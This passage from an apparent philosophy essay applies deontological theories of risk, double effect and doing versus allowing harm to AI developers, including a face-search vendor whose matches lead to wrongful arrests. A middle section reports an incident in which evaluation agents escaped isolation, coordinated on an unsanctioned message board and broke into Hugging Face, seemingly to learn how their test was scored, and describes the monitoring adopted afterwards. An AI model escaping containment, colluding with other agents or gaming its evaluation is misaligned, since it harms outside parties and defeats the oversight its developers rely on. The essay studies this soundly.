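The company can't justify providing each search just by arguing that each is almost certainly harmless, because what it should do depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can give a patient with a minor skin complaint a drug that will almost cure it. Of two other drugs, one would cure it completely and the other would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though it is certain not to be the best choice.

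### A dilemma for absolute constraints

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out the absolutist's choices. A constraint that forbids every act that might violate it forbids nearly everything, as a strict consent rule would, while one that forbids only acts that are certain to violate it almost never applies. So the absolutist needs a limit below which good enough results can justify a risk and above which nothing can.

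The problem with a limit is that risks can each fall below it but together exceed it. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers to save their victims but forbids killing anyone who endangers others by accident, and you cannot tell which these skiers are. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. Considered separately, each skier may be shot. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so apparently you may not shoot both.

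An absolutist could reply that we should judge each shot separately. But suppose you could kill both skiers with one bullet. That single act would have a 15% chance of killing someone innocent. It seems absurd that you may kill both with two bullets but not with one.

Huemer applies the same argument to criminal courts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Suppose the rule also forbids taking more than a 1% risk of punishing an innocent person, and a country convicts people only when their chance of being innocent is below 1 in 100,000. If the chance is usually close to that, a million convictions will include about ten innocent people. If the 1% limit applies to all the trials together, no large country may have criminal courts. If it applies to each juror's own record, the proof needed to convict a defendant depends on who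 is on the jury, because a juror who has already convicted someone who might be innocent is allowed less further risk.

### Whether risks add up across people

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) answer in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* that the total risk does not matter if constraints rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the 8% risk that you will kill him while he is innocent. Neither faces a 15% risk, so neither has a stronger complaint about one bullet than about two. The same reasoning allows courts to convict, since no defendant's chance of being innocent exceeds the limit.

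This reply greatly helps the face-search company. If 340 million Americans share the risk of ten wrongful jailings equally, each has a 1 in 34 million chance of being jailed this year because of a false match, and no plausible limit would forbid imposing a risk that small.

Huemer objects that the reply makes it too easy to justify harming large numbers of people. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Shooting the man exceeds the limit, but destroying a city does not, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. Huemer also points out that the same person may face several small risks. In the face-search case, a man who resembles many suspects may appear in one search after another.

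Aboodi and colleagues seem right that a complaint has to belong to somebody, but the soldier's case shows that the number of victims matters too. The company also has the problem that the risk does not stay spread over 340 million people. Once the software puts a man at the top of its list, and the police arrest people on a match alone, his chance of going to jail rises from one in many millions to near certainty. He can object to that without adding anyone else's risk to his own.

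### Rules for acting under risk

Several philosophers have tried to work out a deontological decision theory, meaning a rule for choosing under uncertainty that still gives constraints special force.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) tries to derive a probability threshold instead of just picking one. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to spend the afternoon painting a friend's house, and you can't remember or reach her. The possible outcomes, from best to worst, are keeping a promise, going to the game having promised nothing, painting when you didn't have to, and breaking a promise. If there is a 50% chance that you promised, then for each outcome, painting is at least as likely as the game to give you a result that good or better, and for two of them it is more likely. You therefore have no reason to choose the game. At 49% the argument fails,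 because the game gives you a 51% chance of at least the second-best outcome and painting only 49%.

In simple cases, then, Tarsney's rule forbids an act that is at least 50% likely to violate a constraint when a safe alternative exists. Tarsney leaves room for stricter rules, and grants that a judge should not convict someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that a fixed limit on risk will sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same conduct, depending on whether we describe it as one act or many. Lee-Stronach offers two rules that avoid this. One ranks options by how well they respect people and considers their benefits only to break ties. It would stop the company from selling, but it would also stop almost everyone else from doing ordinary things. In Barrington's example, Gary can never drive even a very safe car to work, because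 staying at home is slightly less likely to kill someone.

Lee-Stronach's other rule limits how much good results can count when they compete with respect for people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, saving lives counts for at most 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. One may then take up to a 10% risk of killing someone in order to save enough others. Lee-Stronach's reason for the limit is that the value of doing good depends partly on not wronging anyone to do it. If a society's happiness depends on torturing a child, that happiness does little or nothing to justify the torture.

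A ceiling also shrinks the company's safety benefit to almost nothing. If preventing extinction counts for at most 100, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it counts for at most 0.0001. If a wrongful jailing counts as −200, a single search with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one counts as −0.02, which is at least 200 times the size of the research programme's benefit. The search might still be worth making because it helps to catch a criminal, but the research would add hardly anything to the case for searching.

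Barrington objects that a ceiling gives almost no value to saving additional lives once many have been saved. Suppose Gary runs a charity and will save five million lives just by getting to work. He can save one more by taking a car that costs an extra dollar to drive. The first five million bring him so close to the ceiling that, under the rule, he should keep the dollar.

Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, stays closer to expected value. He argues that we should weight each reason by the probability that it applies, and that an act is permissible if the reasons for it then outweigh the reasons that would require us not to do it. A constraint is a heavy reason against an act, and it is heavier for the person who would do the harm than for anyone else. If ten lives must be saved to justify one wrongful jailing, the company again needs to save 2,000 lives in expectation, and it saves 8,000. The expected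 benefit is four times what is required, whether we judge the whole product or a single search.

Lazar would hold the company to a demanding standard of evidence, since the probabilities that count are the ones it would have after doing the research that morality requires. A company that never measured its software's errors could not defend itself by saying it thought errors were rare. Huemer also favours weighing reasons by their probability, but Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology.

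Barrington's own rule, filtered maximization, first excludes every option whose expected wrongdoing exceeds a limit, however much good it would do. It then selects the best of the remaining options, still counting any risk of wrongdoing against each. In Barrington's example, a killing counts as −10 million and the limit is −1,000, which excludes any act with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. If a wrongful jailing is a tenth as bad, a search with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to one counts as −100 and is within the limit, but eleven such searches count as −1,100 and exceed it.

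The table shows how these rules apply to the company, using the figures above. It treats a year of sales as a single choice and counts only safety research as a benefit.

| Rule | One search | A year of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid acts at least 50% likely to violate a constraint (Tarsney) | Allows | Forbids |
| Respect people first, and use benefits only to break ties (Lee-Stronach) | Forbids | Forbids |
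| Put a ceiling on the value of benefits (Lee-Stronach) | Forbids | Forbids |
| Weigh each reason by its probability (Lazar) | Allows | Allows |
| Discard options with too much expected wrongdoing, then choose the best (Barrington) | Allows | Forbids |

Under the rules with a limit, the verdict depends on how much of the company's conduct we judge at once.

Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects multiplying constraints by probabilities. On this view, someone who cannot know what she is able to bring about has different actions open to her than she would if she were certain, so her choice is not just a weaker version of the same choice. This fits the company in one respect, because the company chooses only what to sell and to whom, never whether to jail a particular man.

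### Searches, contracts and the whole product

The company decides how the product works, on what terms to sell it and which contracts to sign, but police officers decide whether to run each search. Tarsney suggests counting choices by what a person can control independently, which would make each contract a separate choice. But the 50% rule would then forbid a contract with one police force for 7,000 searches, which have a 50.3% chance of jailing at least one innocent person, while allowing contracts with seven forces for 1,000 searches each, because the chance for each contract is only 9.5%. The expected number of innocent people jailed is the same in both cases. Tarsney admits to having no worked-out account of what counts as one choice.

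Judging only the whole product has the opposite fault. As with thresholds, needless harm can go unnoticed in a large programme, even when the average error rate is known. Suppose that police forces run 100,000 searches a year. Forces that require other evidence before an arrest run 90,000 of them and jail one innocent person. Forces that arrest on a match alone run the other 10,000 and jail nine. The average is one in 10,000, but the rate for the careless forces is about one in 1,100. If the company dropped those forces, it would lose a tenth of its searches and prevent nine-tenths of the jailings.

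Lazar has argued that whether to judge an act alone or as part of a series can depend on whether the series is justified as a whole and requires the act. The careless contracts are not necessary, so the company has to judge each contract as well as the whole product, as it did when applying a threshold. Even after it drops the careless forces, it can expect one innocent person to be jailed each year, and an absolutist still has to explain how that could be acceptable.

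### Victims nobody can name

The company does not know who this year's ten will be, and many people would find it worse to jail ten people whose names it knew. Tarsney tests this reaction with a chain of cases. Suppose someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then it seems she may do so a thousand times, for different groups of ten, and may take all thousand risks at once by pressing one button. It hardly seems worse if she learns that exactly ten of the thousand targets are innocent, or if she then learns their names. But she would then be knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000.

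An absolutist has to reject one of these steps. Tarsney thinks rejecting the last would be extremely implausible, because it would permit people to kill as long as they avoided finding out who their victims were. The same problem arises for the company. If it mattered whether a vendor knew who its victims were, one that kept no record of arrests would have a better defence than one that followed up every match.

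Contractualists such as Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, but they disagree about cases like this. Some assess a person's complaint in advance, when nearly everyone might accept the risk, while others assess it afterwards, when the man in jail would not. On either view, the company's ignorance of his name does not help justify what it did.

Knowing who will be harmed does change what the company can do. If it knew that its software was about to pick out a particular innocent man, it could withhold the result. Since it doesn't know, it has to arrange protection in advance for whoever the software wrongly picks out.

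### What courts owe defendants and developers owe suspects

Courts deal with the same difficulty by protecting each defendant before punishing him. The prosecution must prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt with evidence about him in particular. He can hear that evidence, have a lawyer challenge it, and appeal. If the court still convicts him wrongly, it has at least not ignored his right to freedom.

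This suggests that an absolutist could interpret the constraint as forbidding punishment without adequate safeguards, rather than forbidding any risk of punishing the innocent. A court can meet that requirement in every trial, however many trials it holds. The absolutist still has to say how much protection is adequate, which is as hard as setting a limit on risk, and a strict reader of Anscombe may feel that this concedes too much. But this interpretation avoids the conclusion that a country may hold one trial but not a million.

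It also explains why carelessness can wrong people even when it doesn't harm them. A court that refused to hear the defence would wrong even the guilty defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about someone who recklessly endangers another person and, by luck, does no harm. If the company sells to a police force that arrests people on matches alone, the company may wrong even suspects who are never jailed, because it showed the same disregard for them as for those who are.

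The company owes suspects less than a court does, but it controls a step that can lead to an arrest, and it owes them protection at that step. In place of a standard of proof, it could measure before any sale how often its top candidate is the wrong person, for each group of people and each quality of photograph. It could then return no name when the error rate is too high. To let suspects respond to the evidence, it could store the photograph, the scores and the full list of candidates from every search, and require police by contract to tell the judge and the person arrested that they used face search. In some of the cases described earlier, detectives did not tell the judge where the name came from or how weak the match was.

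A suspect also needs someone to challenge the match, so the company could give his lawyer the stored records and pay for an independent examiner. Instead of offering an appeal, it could investigate every reported false match, correct the fault and compensate the person. A vendor whose software makes the decision itself, as Derek Mobley says Workday's hiring software did, is closer to a court's position. It owes more, including a reason for the rejection and access to someone who can reverse it.

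These safeguards cost money that the company could otherwise spend on research, but we would not let a court accept weaker evidence because its fines paid for a hospital. Even with the safeguards, the company differs from a criminal court because society can hardly do without criminal courts, while police can investigate crimes without this product. The company therefore has to show that face search is worth the wrongful arrests that still happen when everyone follows the rules.

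## Whether present harms are means to safety or side effects

Even with every safeguard, the face-search company can expect police to jail an innocent person occasionally. The company gains nothing from this, since it would earn as much and do as much research if every match were correct. Many philosophers think this counts in the company's favour, because they hold that harming someone as a means to a good result is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect.

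### The doctrine of double effect

Thomas Aquinas argued that someone may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later writers turned this into a general doctrine. In the versions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes, an act that causes serious harm is permissible only if it meets these conditions:

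- The act is permissible in itself, apart from the harm.
- The agent does not intend the harm, either for its own sake or as a means to the good result.
- The good result is important enough to justify the harm.

The usual illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan 2009) discusses a version in which both are fighting a just war and bomb a military base next to a children's hospital. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the base and knows that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children so that the enemy will surrender in fear, and he bombs the base only because that will make an explosion big enough to kill them. Under the doctrine, the tactical bomber may drop his bombs if destroying the base matters enough, but the terror bomber may not.

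We can tell the pilots apart by supposing that the children somehow survive. The tactical bomber would still have done what he set out to do, while the terror bomber would have failed.

In Catholic tradition, the ban on intending the death of an innocent person is absolute. Others hold only that a harm needs more justification as a means than as a side effect. A threshold deontologist might require saving ten lives for each wrongful jailing that is a side effect, and a hundred for each that is a means. Two hundred jailings would then require saving 2,000 lives if they are side effects and 20,000 if they are means, so research expected to save 8,000 lives would justify them only as side effects.

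### Sorting the harms

The false arrests are side effects by this test, even when the company sells to careless police forces, because it sells to make money and the forces' mistakes don't help it do that.

When a developer copies private messages to train a system that detects dangerous requests, the privacy infringement is a means to safety, because copying the messages itself infringes the senders' privacy and the developer cannot train the system without it. If a hacker later steals the messages, that further harm is a side effect.

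Suppose a developer releases a chatbot early to learn how it fails. If the developer can learn what it wants only by studying people whom the chatbot has hurt, the harm is a means. If it would be glad to find that nobody was hurt, it needs only for many people to use a product that may hurt them, so the means is their exposure to the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction for a surgeon, who does not intend the patient's death but does intend to put him through a dangerous operation. However, the surgeon operates to improve the patient's own chances, while the developer may be exposing its users mainly for other people's benefit.

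A developer may also harm an outsider by testing whether its models can do something dangerous, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It runs such tests to decide what safeguards its models need, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. It had also left off protections that its public products have, to measure the most the models could do.

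The agents nevertheless reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. The independent evaluator METR investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks.

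OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the agents had broken in to get solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week, but they read the agents' messages and reasoning, so their account of the motive deserves more weight.

On either account, the break-in was a side effect of OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do in a closed environment, and damaging another company did not help it find out. OpenAI did not know the attack was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It therefore risked harming outsiders without expecting to harm them, whereas the face-search company expects the jailings.

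OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and changed its training and security because of it. But people can learn from an accident without having caused it for that purpose. The harm would have been a means only if OpenAI had run the test in order to cause a break-in.

### Bennett's objection

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that even the terror bomber need not intend anyone's death. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) explains Bennett's objection that the bomber needs the civilians only to appear dead until the enemy surrenders. If they hid in deep shelters and came out unhurt after the war, his plan would still have worked. So he can say he intends the appearance of death and merely foresees the deaths.

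Almost anyone could use this excuse. The developer that copies private messages could say that it needs only the words, which would be just as useful if every author had given permission. The loss of privacy would then count as a side effect, like the false arrests.

Philippa Foot suggested that killing people is too close to making them look dead for the bomber to intend one without the other. But it is hard to say what counts as too close. McMahan describes a woman who can stop a murderous attacker only with a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas want to say that she intends only to disable him, not to kill him, yet burning a man at close range is about as close to killing him as anything could be.

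We also can't rely on our sense of what someone intended, because it depends partly on whether we approve of what they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A critic and a supporter of face search may therefore disagree about whether its harms were intended, even if they agree on the facts.

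### Quinn's revision

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, accepts that the bomber may not intend the deaths. But the bomber still deliberately involves the victims to serve his purpose, because he needs the explosion to hit them. Quinn thinks that if this involvement harms them, the act is harder to justify than one that causes equal harm as a side effect, because the bomber presumes that the victims are available for his use.

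By this test, the developer can no longer excuse itself by saying that it needs only the words, because it uses the authors' messages for its own purposes and they lose their privacy as a result. Early release also involves people for the developer's purposes, because the developer learns from what happens to them. By contrast, involving Hugging Face served no purpose in OpenAI's test. It would have served one if OpenAI had deliberately let the agents attack real companies to see how far they would get.

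The false arrests are harder to classify. Clearview collected photographs of Angela Lipps and Randal Reid to sell searches, so it seems to have involved both people for its own purposes in a way that led to their arrests. A vendor that only supplies software for a database that police already hold has not used anyone's photograph in this way.

McMahan thinks Quinn's test covers too much. Suppose I ask my rich uncle to run out in the rain and close my car windows, knowing that he has a one-in-a-million chance of being struck by lightning, and lightning kills him. I involved him for my own purposes and he died partly as a result, but I did not use him as the terror bomber uses civilians. Quinn would answer that the test applies only to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent intended, and asking someone to close a window does not violate a right. That answer would not help Clearview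 if collecting the photographs infringed a right to privacy.

But McMahan points out that it would also excuse a nephew who makes the same request hoping that lightning will strike and he will inherit. McMahan therefore looks at the effect the agent intends to have on the person. The act is harder to justify if that effect is bad in itself, or if the agent believes it will cause significant harm or make such harm highly likely.

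This version handles the photographs better. Being in a face database gives most people only a tiny chance of a false arrest, so the arrests are side effects again. But if losing control of one's photograph is itself a harm, Clearview causes that harm as a means.

McMahan also counts exposure to a risk as bad in itself. A developer that wants its users to run into danger to see what happens is therefore like the greedy nephew, even if the danger is small. A developer that only wants people to use its chatbot, and thinks serious harm unlikely, is more like the nephew who wants his windows closed. McMahan allows that consent can remove the objection, so the developer could recruit testers who understand the danger, though their consent would not cover anyone else the chatbot harms.

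The doctrine compares harms of equal size, so none of this makes copying a private message worse than a wrongful jailing.

### Whether intentions matter to what is permissible

Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks it is a mistake to judge whether an act is permissible by the agent's intentions. If a pilot asks whether he may bomb the base, it would be very odd to tell him to examine his reasons for wanting to. On her view, what he may do depends on facts about the base, the children and the war. McMahan replies that nobody has to decide by inspecting his own mind. A pilot who already plans to kill the children to spread terror can ask whether he may carry out that plan, and the answer is no.

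T. M. Scanlon argues that we can choose what to do but not what we see as a reason for doing it, so our reasons cannot determine whether an act is permissible. On his view, a bad intention shows a fault in how someone decided. McMahan responds with the case of a man who could easily save a stranger but would gain nothing by it and doesn't care whether she lives. The man can't choose to see her need as a reason, so if Scanlon were right, it seems he would do nothing wrong by letting her die.

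McMahan also warns that the same objection threatens the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which many critics of double effect want to keep. Suppose a man is about to be murdered by an enemy, and saving him would break several of your bones. You may let the man die, but you may not shoot him first to preserve his organs for transplants, although he will die either way. Whether you violate his right not to be killed by you depends on what you do, even when your choice makes no difference to what he suffers. McMahan thinks a right could depend on what you intend in the same way.

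Thomson's objection still has some force when applied to companies. Suppose two vendors sell the same product on the same terms, and police jail the same ten people in each case. One vendor regrets the arrests, while the other secretly wants them so it can study how its software fails. Both vendors harm the ten people equally.

But if the vendors spotted a false match before police acted on it, the first would warn the police, while the second would let the arrest go ahead. Similarly, a developer that released a chatbot to learn from its failures might see it encouraging a user to hurt himself. If the developer lets the conversation continue to learn more, it is using him. Outsiders can check for this kind of conduct without guessing at anyone's motives.

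Even for someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect, other people's intentions are a poor guide to which harms to prevent first. McMahan would save 101 people from accidentally falling off a cliff before saving 100 others from being pushed. A regulator with limited staff should likewise pay more attention to how many people a product harms, and how badly, than to whether the harm was a means to the company's goal.

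### What a vendor owes the people it harms as a side effect

A doctor may not treat the pain of a kidney stone with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she intends only to relieve the pain. The good has to be proportionate to the harm, a moral requirement distinct from the proportionality test that courts use. The doctrine of double effect doesn't specify how much good justifies a given harm, so the face-search company still has to show that the revenue for safety research and the crimes its product helps solve justify the jailings.

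The company also has to reduce the harm. Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to keep that harm as small as they can. The company therefore cannot refuse safeguards just because they would leave less money for research. In the earlier example, it lost a tenth of its searches by dropping the careless police forces, but prevented nine-tenths of the jailings. If the research also shrinks by a tenth, it saves 800 fewer lives in expectation. A threshold deontologist who requires ten lives saved for each jailing would accept keeping those forces as customers only if doing so saved at least 1,800 lives.

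The laws of war show how demanding this duty can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, armies must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, warn them of attacks when circumstances permit, and move those under their control away from military targets where feasible. A vendor could similarly publish the names of the police forces that use its software, and remove people from its database if they ask or if the software has wrongly matched them.

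OpenAI took some precautions but missed others. One of its teams noticed the agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led to the agents being found by staff, who decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on this test. It found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Leaving off the filters that block hacking was part of measuring what the models could do, but OpenAI could have watched the agents without making the test less useful.

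OpenAI now requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It also expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Similarly, a face-search vendor that learned of a possible false arrest by a police force could suspend that force's searches until the force showed that it had evidence besides the match.

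## When the developer is itself a source of the danger

The face-search company describes itself as a bystander that at worst fails to save people from a danger others created. A company that also builds frontier AI does not fit that description, because one of its own models might cause the catastrophe.

People who build such models sometimes say this themselves. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes these remarks and accuses the company of building what its own staff regard as a weapon of mass destruction. Hubinger's figure is for AI in general,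 so it does not measure how much of the danger comes from Anthropic.

Suppose the face-search company also trains frontier models, one of which might kill everyone. If the company would be allowing those deaths, its safety research is a kind of rescue, and rescuing people does not usually justify harming others. If the company would be causing them, its research only reduces a harm that it could avoid by not building the model. But the company may have already released the model. It can then no longer avoid the dangerous act, and can only decide whether to stop that act from killing anyone.

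### The poisoned teapot

Philosophers call this last possibility letting oneself do harm. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh discusses Jason Hanna's case of a woman who put poison in a teapot this morning. A man will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. If she kept quiet, she would let her earlier act kill him, though she would not be poisoning him a second time.

Suppose the woman has time either to warn the man about the tea she poisoned or to pull two strangers out of a pond they fell into through no fault of hers. Most people think she should warn the man, although that saves fewer lives. But suppose instead that two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by running over a stranger who is stuck on the road. Most people think she may not do that, just as she may not run over a stranger to save two people from somebody else's poison.

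The two judgments are hard to explain together. If keeping quiet were as bad as killing, the woman on the road would have to choose between killing one person and killing two, and it is unclear why she should kill two. If keeping quiet were no worse than letting a stranger die, she would have no reason to put the man ahead of the two people in the pond.

Unruh suggests that keeping quiet allows harm, but that we have special obligations to people we have wronged by putting them in danger. These obligations are stronger than the duty to help strangers but weaker than the duty not to kill. They apply even when we are not to blame. If someone else had mislabelled the poison as sugar, the woman should still go back as soon as she found out.

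Hanna rejected a similar explanation, using the example of a sleepwalker who will become violent unless she buys an expensive drug. She should buy it even if donating the money would prevent more harm, although she hasn't wronged anybody yet. Unruh answers that we can also have obligations to people we can foresee wronging. For example, someone prone to drunk driving should order a cab before going out, even if the ride costs more than saving a life through an effective charity.

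The cab example affects the earlier comparison, in which bednets saved about three times as many lives as safety research for the same money. On Unruh's account, a company whose own models create the danger should pay for safety research before bednets, as the drinker should pay for the cab, but it gets less credit for doing so. If its models add a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and its research removes that risk, the company has saved nobody on balance. It cannot weigh the 8,000 expected lives saved against the people in jail, because those lives would not have been in danger without the company.

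Ingmar Persson suspects that the woman who ignores the pond is being self-indulgent. He asks why she should care more about her own violations of rights than about equally serious violations by other people. Unruh takes this worry seriously, partly because people seem willing to prioritise even their own possible victims. It seems permissible for the woman to leave five strangers to die of arsenic while she goes to pour away tea that she is only 75% sure she poisoned. Unruh does not say how unlikely the poisoning would have to be before the woman should save the strangers instead. The chance that a developer's own AI will cause a catastrophe may be far below 75%, in which case the developer has a weaker claim than the woman to put its own dangers first.

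### Harming one person to undo a threat to others

The people whom police jail are like the stranger on the road, because they did nothing to create the danger from the company's models. It would be strange if the company's recklessness made harming them easier to justify. A threshold deontologist might let the woman run over the stranger if enough people were about to drink the tea, but Unruh's account gives no reason to lower that threshold when the woman is responsible for the poison.

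However, the case is awkward for the defence of constraints that holds each person responsible only for her own violations, because the woman would cause every death herself. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that this defence gives no guidance to someone who could kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. Johnson rejects the view that people may violate constraints to minimise their own total violations. She proposes instead that constraints depend on the time as well as the agent, so the woman should be concerned with what she does now.

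One reason to focus on the present is that we have more control over what we do now than over what we did before or will do later. The woman cannot take back the poisoning, but she can decide not to run anyone over. Unruh finds this reason in work by Judith Jarvis Thomson and Fiona Woollard.

Côté (2021) defends the opposite view in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, arguing that we have a duty to violate some rights if we would otherwise go on to violate a greater number of rights that are at least as stringent. Côté argues that this duty follows from widely accepted principles about consistent choice over time.

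An invented example shows the appeal of arguing from consistency. Ana has promised to drive a neighbour to the airport on Monday. The trip will use up fuel she cannot replace and will need on Friday, when she has promised each of five patients a ride to hospital. If she keeps her promise on Monday, she will break five on Friday. On Sunday she would have rejected a plan to keep one promise and break five, and on Friday she will wish she had rejected it, so it seems irrational to follow it on Monday.

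A defender of Johnson's view can reply that the example persuades us because missing a lift is a small wrong. If Ana had to kill the neighbour on Monday to avoid killing five people on Friday, he could fairly object to dying because of how she would otherwise act later in the week. The consistency of her choices would not answer his objection.

Even if Côté is right, the argument does little to justify what the face-search company does. It applies only when violating rights now is necessary to avoid violating more of them later, and a company can normally avoid killing people with a future model by not building it. The company might say that pressure from rivals will lead it to build the model anyway. But then, like the drinker who should order a cab, it should guard against that in advance, in a way that doesn't put an innocent person in jail. It could give a regulator the power to block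 the model's release, or sign a contract that makes release ruinously expensive.

### Stopping, or protecting people from rivals

A developer therefore has difficulty defending present harms by pointing to a future catastrophe. If the catastrophe would come from models the developer has yet to build, it can prevent its own contribution by stopping development, which normally wrongs nobody. If the catastrophe would come from rivals' models, the developer's research is a form of aid, and the constraint against harming people applies fully.

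The developer may argue that its own dangerous model makes no difference, since rivals would build one anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, describe an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator and knows that if she refuses, a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale. They think she should still refuse, because selling would make her an active party to what happens to the dictator's victims. In the same way, a developer whose model kills people is an active party to their deaths, even if a rival's model would otherwise have killed them.

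Stopping may also cost less than developers suggest. Newport is most worried about a narrow class of AI agents that run for long periods without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on what they may do. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these with almost no effect on their projected revenue, though he gives no figures. He also doubts that such agents could become superintelligent on their own, so he fears serious damage more than extinction.

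Some developers cannot remove the danger just by stopping. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, it cannot recall the copies. Like the woman with the teapot, the company should warn people, pay for defences and help others to find the flaws. Unruh's discussion also suggests a reason for caution before release. If we ought to reverse our wrong decisions when we can, we should be reluctant to make decisions we cannot reverse, such as publishing the weights.

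Withdrawing a system can also harm people. Suppose a hospital relies on the company's model to detect heart attacks, and the company switches it off overnight. On Woollard's account of doing and allowing, as MacAskill and Mogensen describe it, removing a protection that belongs to the victim can count as doing harm rather than only ceasing to help. A hospital that has paid for the year has a good claim that the protection is its own, so the company should give notice and keep the service running while the hospital finds a replacement. This reason for withdrawing slowly does not apply to sales to police forces that make careless arrests.

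A person can also do harm by keeping still. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case from Jonathan Bennett in which an earthquake throws you onto another person's chest, and she will suffocate unless you move. Lying there seems much closer to killing her than to letting her die. A company whose agents are attacking someone's computers is in a similar position. The attack may continue without any further action by the company, but the company is running the system that carries it out.

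### Whether everything we do harms someone

A developer might reply more sweepingly that every option open to it does harm, including shutting down, so a constraint against doing harm cannot tell it what to choose. MacAskill and Mogensen offer the most careful argument for something like this. Their target is ordinary deontology, and they call it the Paralysis Argument because it seems to forbid almost any action:

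1. Ordinary acts change who is born. Driving to the supermarket delays other drivers slightly, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg.
2. The people born as a result affect others in turn. Some cause fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and some prevent accidents that would have. Over the centuries, one drive may cause and prevent thousands of deaths.
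3. Nobody can foresee these effects, so the driver has no more reason to expect benefits than harms.
4. Most deontologists think that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons to benefit people, and stronger than the reasons against allowing harm.
5. The unforeseeable harms of driving therefore outweigh its unforeseeable benefits. They also outweigh the groceries, because there are so many of them.
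6. Someone who stays at home seems to allow most of what follows instead of causing it, so we should do as little as possible.

Suppose that driving will cause a hundred deaths and prevent a hundred, and that a death we cause counts ten times as much as one we prevent or allow. Driving then scores −1,000 + 100, or −900. Staying at home allows a hundred deaths and a hundred rescues, so it scores −100 + 100, or zero.

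The zero depends on counting a rescue that we allow as much as one that we carry out. MacAskill and Mogensen defend this with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five whom you cannot reach. You should let the other person have it, so doing good yourself seems to have no great extra value.

They think the conclusion that people should sit still until they starve is absurd, and that there must therefore be a fault in the principles that lead to it.

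James Lenman would reject the argument's third step, because he thinks effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee are normally irrelevant to what she may do. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that "foreseeable" is hard to define. If it means having a probability above some fixed cutoff, someone would have to ignore a chance just below the cutoff, whether it was a chance of killing one person or a million.

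Another objection is that the chain of causes is too long and obscure for the driver to count as doing the harm at its end. They reply with the example of a magician's box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. If you press the button on top knowing that this will leave a woman in the front row dead, you have killed her. AI developers do not fully understand how their models work either, and the example suggests that this would not excuse them if they had good reason to expect a model to kill.

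### Unruh's reply and the ambulance

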